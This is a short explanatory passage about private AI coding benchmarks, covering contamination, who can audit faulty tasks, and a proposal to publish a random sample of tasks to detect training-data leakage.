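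Private benchmarks stay uncontaminated for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by auditing individual tasks, but only the owner of a private benchmark can audit it this way. The owner may also be comparing its own model with others, as Cursor does with its private CursorBench. Testing another company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company's servers, so keeping even a private benchmark uncontaminated depends on that company not training on the tasks.

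Publishing a random sample of the tasks would let outsiders check their quality while keeping the rest private. If later models do much better on the published tasks than on the private ones, the published tasks have probably leaked into the models' training data.
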